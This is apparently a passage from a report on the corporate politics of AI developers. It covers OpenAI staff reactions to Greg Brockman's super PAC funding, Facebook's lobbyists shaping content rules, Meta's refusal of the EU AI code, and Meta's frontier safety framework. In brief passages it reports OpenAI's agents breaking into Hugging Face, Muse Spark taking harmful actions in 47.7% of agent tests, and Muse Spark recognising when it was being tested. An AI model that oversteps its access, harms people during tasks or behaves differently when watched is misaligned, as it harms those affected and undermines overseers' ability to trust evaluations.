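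Some of the technical staff were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said staff could now show the post to congressional aides. Jain's remark suggests that the super PAC had become a practical problem for technical people who talk to Congress. It is awkward for a researcher to explain why a model needs stronger safeguards to an aide whose boss fears attack ads from a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president.

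Staff argued on Slack for ten more days after the statement. During that time, the super PAC's network embarrassed OpenAI again. OpenAI had written that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, or faking grassroots opinion. Days later, Build American AI, part of the network, admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous X accounts that the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had exposed as fakes.

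In a Slack message to staff on 11 June, Brockman said he felt terrible that Leading the Future "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there. He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". He didn't announce this publicly. The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

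### Employees pay for the other side

Some OpenAI employees were also funding an opposing super PAC, Guardrails Alliance. Democratic organisers founded it with money from tech workers, and it supports candidates who want tighter rules for frontier developers. Press reports give different totals for the OpenAI employees' donations, mostly because they count different donors.

Mission Local found $205,000 in donations from two employees in federal filings through the end of June. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, a researcher, gave $5,000. In July, WIRED reported more than $215,000 from seven employees. The difference, according to Fearn's breakdown, is that Wolfe and another alignment researcher, Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each, and the super PAC said at least three more employees would appear in later filings. The "more than $200,000" in other reports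 is the same sum, rounded.

Cerón Uribe therefore gave more than 90% of the $215,000, so the total is weak evidence of how many colleagues agreed with him. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold private companies accountable. He spent at least $428,000 in all, including gifts to candidates and to another super PAC supporting Bores.

Direct gifts to candidates better show how widespread the feeling was, because the law caps them at a few thousand dollars per election. Mission Local counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000, and 17 who gave a total of $93,000 to the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, the author of California's bills. Some may have given to both. The donors are a small fraction of OpenAI's thousands of employees, though many who agreed with them presumably gave nothing.

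Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, while the main committee of its opponent, Leading the Future, had raised $75.8 million.

### Why Brockman stopped

Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had caused the reversal, and the headline of Lovely's report credits employees. Guardrails Alliance has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Brockman's message to staff supports part of it, since he wrote about the effect on "people here". He also said nothing publicly about the decision for more than three months, though an executive who mainly wanted to repair OpenAI's reputation with voters would have had good reason to announce it.

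WIRED published its story on the employees' donations in July, a month after the message, so that publicity can't have prompted it. The open letter in which about 100 Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse the super PAC's money can't have prompted it either, because it came in September.

Still, Brockman seems to have had doubts before the June argument. In February, Leading the Future told the Times that his second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It hadn't arrived by the end of March, two months before Kwon previewed the statement. In a May interview with the Wall Street Journal, Brockman said he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In the June message he said he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it", which sounds as if he wanted to change the group's direction before he considered leaving it.

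The most likely explanation is that Brockman was unhappy with how the super PAC was spending his money, and that his colleagues' objections made it harder for him to keep funding it. In the passages reporters quoted, he regretted the distraction but did not say that Leading the Future was wrong about regulation.

### Whether a president's money can be separate

OpenAI's statement about outside groups is formally true, since federal filings list the $25 million under the Brockmans' names and a super PAC can't commit a company to a policy. OpenAI's rule about personal donations also protects Cerón Uribe, who was using his own money to oppose his company's president. If OpenAI had ordered Brockman to stop, researchers might reasonably have worried that it would order them to stop too.

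The people who ran the network were less careful about the distinction. At its launch, Leading the Future claimed to represent "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", although its best-known link to a leading AI developer was Brockman. On 3 May Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later said that the "corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with the two men who run the super PAC.

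OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for the Brockmans, which would reconcile his messages with the denials. But if someone who runs part of the network thinks of Brockman's money as OpenAI's, state legislators probably won't distinguish between the two either.

Transformer also noticed that the network's positions had begun to follow OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill after OpenAI did, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. The endorsements may reflect OpenAI's influence, but another explanation is that the network had little to lose by making them. The Illinois bill had already passed, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act months earlier.

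Brockman's political spending is hard to separate from OpenAI even if nobody coordinated anything. He helps run the company whose regulation is at stake, and he has described the spending as serving its mission. OpenAI's policy chief also advised on the super PAC's creation, which the company's 1 June statement did not mention. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider how executives' personal donations affect a company's reputation when those donations overlap with its regulatory interests.

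OpenAI could ask anyone with authority over its policy positions not to fund or advise political groups that campaign on AI regulation. This rule would cover Brockman and Lehane but not ordinary employees such as Cerón Uribe. Limiting a few executives' political freedom is a real drawback, but they have other ways to influence AI policy.

Anthropic took the opposite approach and gave $20 million in its own name to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). That money clearly represents the company, but it also gives sceptical officials a reason to treat Anthropic's warnings about risk as part of a campaign.

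### What scarce researchers could change

Competitors want to hire senior AI researchers. Zhao Li, who studies corporate politics at New York University, told Mission Local that their talent is hard to replace, so they "command quite a bit of power in the labor market".

OpenAI's leaders had already seen that power in November 2023, when the staff's threat to leave together helped to bring Sam Altman back after the board removed him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had promised a job to anyone who wanted one (Fortune, 2023). In 2026 an unhappy researcher could consider moving to Anthropic, whose chief executive gave $1 million to a pro-safety super PAC that five of his staff also funded. Brockman knew that staff could resign over Leading the Future, although the published accounts don't say that anyone threatened to.

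Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June, after transferring $20 million to its affiliates. The Brockmans' second gift, which the employees stopped, would have raised that to $56.5 million. But the employees couldn't recover the first $25 million, and the super PAC still had other donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had put in another $25 million earlier in the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Bores lost his primary less than two weeks after Brockman's message. By late October, the network had spent about $35 million on the year's elections.

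It is less clear whether staff changed any of OpenAI's policy positions. The most likely example is in Illinois. Employees expressed disappointment that OpenAI was supporting a bill to shield AI companies from liability, and within weeks it dropped that bill and endorsed the stronger one with compulsory audits. The timing is consistent with staff influence, but OpenAI has not published an explanation that mentions the staff, as Brockman's message did. Lehane also wanted large states to adopt similar laws, and the stronger bill served that plan better than the liability shield did.

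OpenAI's later support for audits is even harder to credit to the employees. In September, Lehane said the company was backing two bipartisan bills that would require AI developers to undergo independent audits. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave the company a strong reason of its own to look serious about oversight. OpenAI hasn't moved towards the super PAC's critics on data centres. Yildirim reports that the company is helping to fund a new group that will try to prevent local moratoriums.

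An earlier case suggests that dissent alone can do little. When some employees signed the 2024 statement supporting SB 1047, Kwon sent staff a note encouraging them to sign if they wanted to, according to Lapowsky. OpenAI kept opposing the bill. A donation is easier to stop than a company's opposition to a bill because one person can make the decision, and Brockman could stop donating without OpenAI giving up any of its legislative aims.

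This kind of leverage also belongs more to employees as a group than to any one of them. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Korbak and colleagues, three safety researchers at the company. OpenAI dismissed all three that autumn, although they too had rare skills and one of them, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing". OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with speaking out, but the three wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

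## Facebook's public policy team, its content rules, and Meta's later stance on AI

Leaks have exposed far more of Facebook's internal arguments than of any frontier developer's. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave US regulators a large cache of company documents, and her lawyers gave Congress a redacted copy. These documents and earlier leaks record several years of disputes in which staff who studied harm on the platform proposed a fix and the lobbying department objected. Facebook renamed itself Meta in autumn 2021. Joel Kaplan, the lobbyist at the centre of many of these disputes, now speaks for the company on AI.

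### One department for the rules and the governments

Content policy staff at Facebook wrote the rules on what people could post. Public policy staff dealt with governments and politicians. Engineers and data scientists on the integrity teams measured problems such as false news and adjusted the ranking software, which determines what each user sees.

Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, ran public policy. The staff who wrote and enforced the content rules also reported to him, according to Politico reporting summarised in the Benton Institute's *Facebook staff complained for years about their lobbyists’ power*. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, complained in 2020 that one organisation was "responsible for both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy".

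Facebook's integrity teams, which were spread across the company, also needed the agreement of its lobbyists. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal investigation (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), describes a review that employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments all had to approve every significant new ranking change meant to reduce harm. If they couldn't agree, the dispute went to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg.

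Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the review, said it addressed a reasonable worry that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. In 2016 Gizmodo had reported that Facebook contractors were suppressing conservative news. An internal investigation didn't substantiate the charge, but the charge hurt the company's standing with Republicans, and Kaplan became more involved in ranking decisions afterwards.

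### Three proposals and the objections to them

The best-documented dispute concerned Sparing Sharing, a 2017 proposal to reduce the spread of posts that owed their popularity to the most active accounts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led integrity work on the news feed, wanted the change. Facebook's software promoted posts that attracted likes, shares and comments, so a user who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence than one who reacted to 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Some were on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Facebook's data scientists thought the change would also help against spam and Russian-style manipulation.

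Kaplan and other executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a troop of Girl Scouts who became hyperactive users to sell cookies. Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and told the team to go ahead, but with the weighting cut by 80%. If the original design would have cut a post's extra reach by half, the approved one would have cut it by about a tenth. He also asked the team not to bring him anything like it again, and Uribe left within the year.

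Both sides confirmed the outline of this story to the Journal. Uribe said he had championed the proposal and had left because he was frustrated by executives' narrow focus on American politics. Kaplan didn't remember the Girl Scouts but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. His question was fair, and Uribe's team could have answered it by counting how many of the most active accounts belonged to ordinary enthusiasts.

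Another proposal dealt with hate speech. After two years of work, a large team found that most of the "worst of the worst" language on Facebook attacked minority groups. The team urged executives to rebuild the automatic filters to focus on removing those posts before anyone saw them. Facebook's leaders balked at the plan, according to a Washington Post story excerpted on Election Law Blog. Two people familiar with the debate said that Kaplan and other executives feared the system would favour some vulnerable groups over others. The researchers had no special authority on fairness between groups, though they knew which groups were receiving the abuse.

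The objection in July 2020 was more plainly political. Staff had prepared changes to the software that recommends groups to users, and decision-makers vetoed them. *Political Influences on Content Policy*, an internal Facebook memo, quotes their reason, which was that a visible drop in traffic for the affected pages could lead to accusations of bias "against certain political entities" during the election. In the quoted passage, they don't dispute that the changes would reduce harm. The passage doesn't identify who vetoed the changes, so this case shows that political fears stopped a safeguard, but not that Kaplan's department stopped it alone.

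### A report that left out Russia

Facebook's white paper on election interference is the closest parallel in these documents to a system card, because the company used it to tell the public what its own investigators had found. Before the 2016 election, Facebook's security researchers discovered accounts that foreign military hackers apparently controlled. After American intelligence officials accused Russia in January 2017, staff argued for three months about what to disclose.

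The 13-page paper Facebook published in April never mentioned Russia, according to *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a Washington Post report republished by the Anchorage Daily News. The paper said only that Facebook's data did "not contradict" the intelligence agencies' conclusion. Someone familiar with the Washington office recalled hearing that naming Russia would "anger the administration". Staff had also debated whether the evidence was strong enough to name anyone.

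Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the security team itself had recommended not naming a country, and that there had been broad agreement with this. Some employees thought the paper was incomplete, but the Post doesn't say whether any of them belonged to the security team.

In a speech in Washington in September 2019, Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, defended the company's policy of not fact-checking politicians, saying it wasn't Facebook's role to intervene when they speak. That summer, some employees had warned in an internal presentation, based on their own survey of users, that the exemption protected content "especially likely to deceive", Heath reported in *Facebook Researchers Found Its ‘Political Whitelist’ Influenced Misinformation Spread*. Clegg's principle may still have been right, since many people don't want a company judging politicians' honesty. But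 the research on the policy's harms stayed inside the company, so the public couldn't weigh it against his argument.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook generally responded that public policy staff were one voice among several and looked for effects that engineers had missed. Kaplan told the Journal that he was trying to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process" and that he and other executives had approved some of the changes. The approved changes included penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, replied in *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) that the Journal had picked out a couple of rejected initiatives and ignored dozens of other changes that drew on the company's research.

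The Washington Examiner's *Facebook employees pushed for greater censorship of conservative publishers, documents show* interpreted similar material in the opposite way. According to the article, employees wanted tighter limits on right-wing publishers, but managers held the employees back, partly because they feared a conservative backlash.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as unfair. Facebook's researchers had found a larger network of bad accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a neutral rule against clickbait would affect conservatives more. Suppose 1,000 pages publish clickbait, 700 of them right-leaning and 300 left-leaning, and a filter catches nine in ten of each. It penalises 630 conservative pages and 270 liberal ones. A lobbyist who expects a call from an angry senator judges the rule by the gap between those totals, while an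 engineer considers it fair because the filter catches the same share of pages on both sides.

The better test is whether the filter makes mistakes more often for one side. If it penalised 10% of innocent conservative pages and 2% of innocent liberal ones, it would be biased, and engineers might not have checked for this. A policy reviewer can improve the work by asking for those error rates, but blocking the filter because it penalises 630 conservative pages and only 270 liberal ones replaces a technical judgement with a political one.

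In some recorded cases, public policy staff intervened for reasons that had little to do with correcting mistakes. Facebook penalised publishers as "repeat offenders" when fact-checkers had rated several of their posts false. In early 2020, public policy staff challenged many of these penalties, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU, and Facebook overturned them. In one request, they described the publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about bias. That description could help a reviewer predict how much trouble a penalty would cause, but not decide whether the publisher deserved it. Kaplan has said that he "consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers" and that no list exempted particular publishers from the misinformation rules.

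Kaplan's party affiliation doesn't fully explain the pattern. In India, a public policy executive opposed applying the "dangerous individual" label to a politician who had posted hate speech, and warned of the likely political fallout. Facebook acknowledged the warning but said it wasn't the only factor. Stamos wrote that outside the United States the company generally recruited its local policy heads from the ruling party. Lobbyists have to get along with whoever is in power, and in Washington from 2017 to early 2021 that meant a Republican president.

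### The proposal to separate the two jobs

Several employees concluded that Facebook should take content decisions away from the people who managed its relations with governments. In June 2020 a leader of the civic integrity team complained that staff had to apply Zuckerberg's principles on speech consistently while also planning for how governments would react. A colleague reported that content policy staff felt pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers.

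An internal memo that September called for a "firewall" around content decisions and reported that some directors wanted to formally exclude political considerations. It pointed to newspapers, which keep advertising sales separate from editing, and to Twitter and Google, which had more distinct safety teams. The Financial Times obtained the memo among Haugen's documents, and The Irish Times ran the FT's story as *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*.

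In December 2020, a data scientist made the fullest case for keeping public policy staff out of enforcement decisions, in the memo that also described the July veto. According to the text that Business Insider relayed from Politico, public policy staff commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive people or publishers. The data scientist proposed that Facebook enforce its existing rules without advice from any department that dealt with outsiders. Public policy staff would still explain the decisions to politicians. Facebook already enforced its advertising rules in roughly this way.

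Facebook had justified involving the lobbyists by citing their knowledge of languages, local politics and regulation. The data scientist answered that an independent team could supply the same knowledge. The memo also discussed another possible safeguard, Facebook's recently created outside oversight board. The board could rule on individual posts but had no say over ranking changes or repeat-offender penalties, where most of the disputed decisions occurred.

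Colleagues raised good objections in the comments. One thought the memo was probably right but that following it might hasten the company's demise, because angry governments could ban it, break it up or tax it. The Shorenstein Center, a research centre at Harvard, makes a similar point about India, where a company has to weigh its integrity against being able to operate at all. India had shut off internet access more often than any other country for five years running. Another commenter thought Facebook was already removing too much speech. The memo's author replied that this was a hard trade-off and conceded that the memo's argument wasn't fully coherent.

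An insider chose the cases in the memo, so it can't show how often public policy staff approved a change without complaint. But it includes the staff's own written reasons, which are stronger evidence than a former employee's memory. Facebook declined to tell the Financial Times whether anything had come of the proposed separation. Anthropic made a partial separation of this kind in 2026, when it moved its research teams out of the department that lobbies.

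### Meta refuses the European code

Kaplan had become Meta's chief global affairs officer by July 2025, when the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

On 18 July Kaplan announced that Meta wouldn't sign the code, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". His main reasons were that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared other businesses' concern that this overreach would hold back AI in Europe, according to the Reuters report in *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource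 Centre.

Most of Meta's competitors signed. Two weeks later, Kroet counted 26 initial signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. The European Commission also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

xAI's signature weakens Kaplan's case a little, because Meta could also have accepted the safety chapter and refused the rest, so an objection to the copyright rules, for example, can't explain the whole decision. In the passages that reporters quoted, Kaplan didn't name a safety test or safeguard that Meta would have trouble carrying out. OpenAI's letter against California's SB 1047 didn't name one either.

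His point about uncertainty is also hard to assess without specifics. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. A code can go beyond the law and still make it easier for a company to know whether it has complied. A company that refuses to sign keeps more freedom over its methods but has to persuade the regulator that they are good enough.

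Meta is still bound by the AI Act itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

There is no public record of what Meta's safety staff thought of the code. Lawyers are the right people to judge whether it exceeds the Act, and testers whether its testing requirements are useful or wasteful, but the public heard about both questions from Meta's head of global affairs.

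### Who decides under Meta's frontier framework

Meta's safety documents present a more technical group of authors and decision-makers. The company adopted its first frontier framework in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). An archived copy of the web page about the framework, held by ConductAtlas (2026), lists "Meta Public Policy" among its categories. The label is a hint that the policy department published the page, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the contents.

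The second version came out in April 2026 under a new name, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct or shut down an AI system. Meta explained in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that this version added loss of control and a promise to publish a report on the risks of each frontier release.

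The Chief AI Officer and their subordinate, the Director of Alignment and Risk, have most of the authority. After staff test a model without its safeguards, the two executives rate its risk "moderate or lower", "high" or "critical". Staff then add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and the executives can approve the launch, ask for more tests or demand stronger protection. Policy is listed among the disciplines that might contribute to the risk assessment, along with engineering, security, law and several others.

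Formally, then, a lobbyist can't block a launch or change a rating. But the Chief AI Officer presumably wants Meta's models to succeed, so the arrangement replaces one conflict of interest with another. Meta is also preparing a channel for employees to report violations of the framework, anonymously if they wish. Those reports will go to an internal governance team and to the two executives whose decisions an employee might be reporting.

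Muse Spark was the first model to go through this process. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the company's technical safety and security teams as its authors and lists Summer Yue, a Meta employee, as the contact for questions, rather than a press office. The report rates the model "high" for chemical and biological risk before safeguards and "moderate or lower" afterwards.

The report includes results that a lobbyist would probably have wanted to leave out. In one test of AI agents, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 took none. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined, which makes good behaviour in those tests less reassuring. These disclosures are evidence that policy staff did not heavily edit the report, though someone may still have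 removed worse results.

One sentence in the report leaves it unclear whether the Policy team signed off on the ratings or was only kept informed while the two executives did. The executives regularly consulted the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams, and Meta writes that "this review resulted in" agreement on how widely to release the model and "sign-off on the risk threshold determinations".

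### How far Facebook's experience applies

Facebook's history is most relevant to frontier developers that are organised in a similar way. At OpenAI, the economists who study job losses reportedly answer to the head of global affairs, much as Facebook's rule-writers answered to Kaplan. Economists in that position can tell which findings their boss would not welcome, even without an explicit order.

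The right to object before launch is also relevant to frontier AI companies. Facebook's lobbyists rarely needed the final say because their objections sent disputes to Zuckerberg. A busy chief executive who hears two departments disagree may compromise, which is roughly what happened with Sparing Sharing. A frontier developer's chief executive could likewise compromise on a tester's request for a stricter filter, and a filter at a fifth of its intended strength might not stop anyone from getting help with a weapon.

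But Facebook's disputes were about political speech, where almost any rule helps one party more than another. A test of whether a model can help a novice grow a virus doesn't favor either party, so politicians are unlikely to call the score biased, and policy staff have less reason to fight over it. Their incentives are commercial and regulatory, because a "high" risk rating can delay a launch, require costly safeguards and attract a regulator's attention.

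Outsiders can check a model more easily than they could check Facebook's ranking software. Nobody outside the company could have run Sparing Sharing at full strength to see what was lost through Zuckerberg's 80% cut. Apollo Research could test Muse Spark, and anyone with access to a released model can try to get past its safeguards. Policy staff therefore have a practical reason not to soften a result that someone else may soon reproduce. That reason is much weaker for models that a company uses only internally, and for research on subjects such as jobs, where the company holds the data.

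The political disputes also remain, because people ask chatbots about politics. In the same announcement that covered weapons and loss of control, Meta reported that it had tested Muse Spark for ideological balance and found it "at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias". If a tester proposed correcting a false election claim that the model repeats, and one party made that claim far more often than the other, Kaplan's old objection about unequal effects would apply again. Meta doesn't say in its account of the Muse Spark launch whether the Policy team that took part in the review reports to him.
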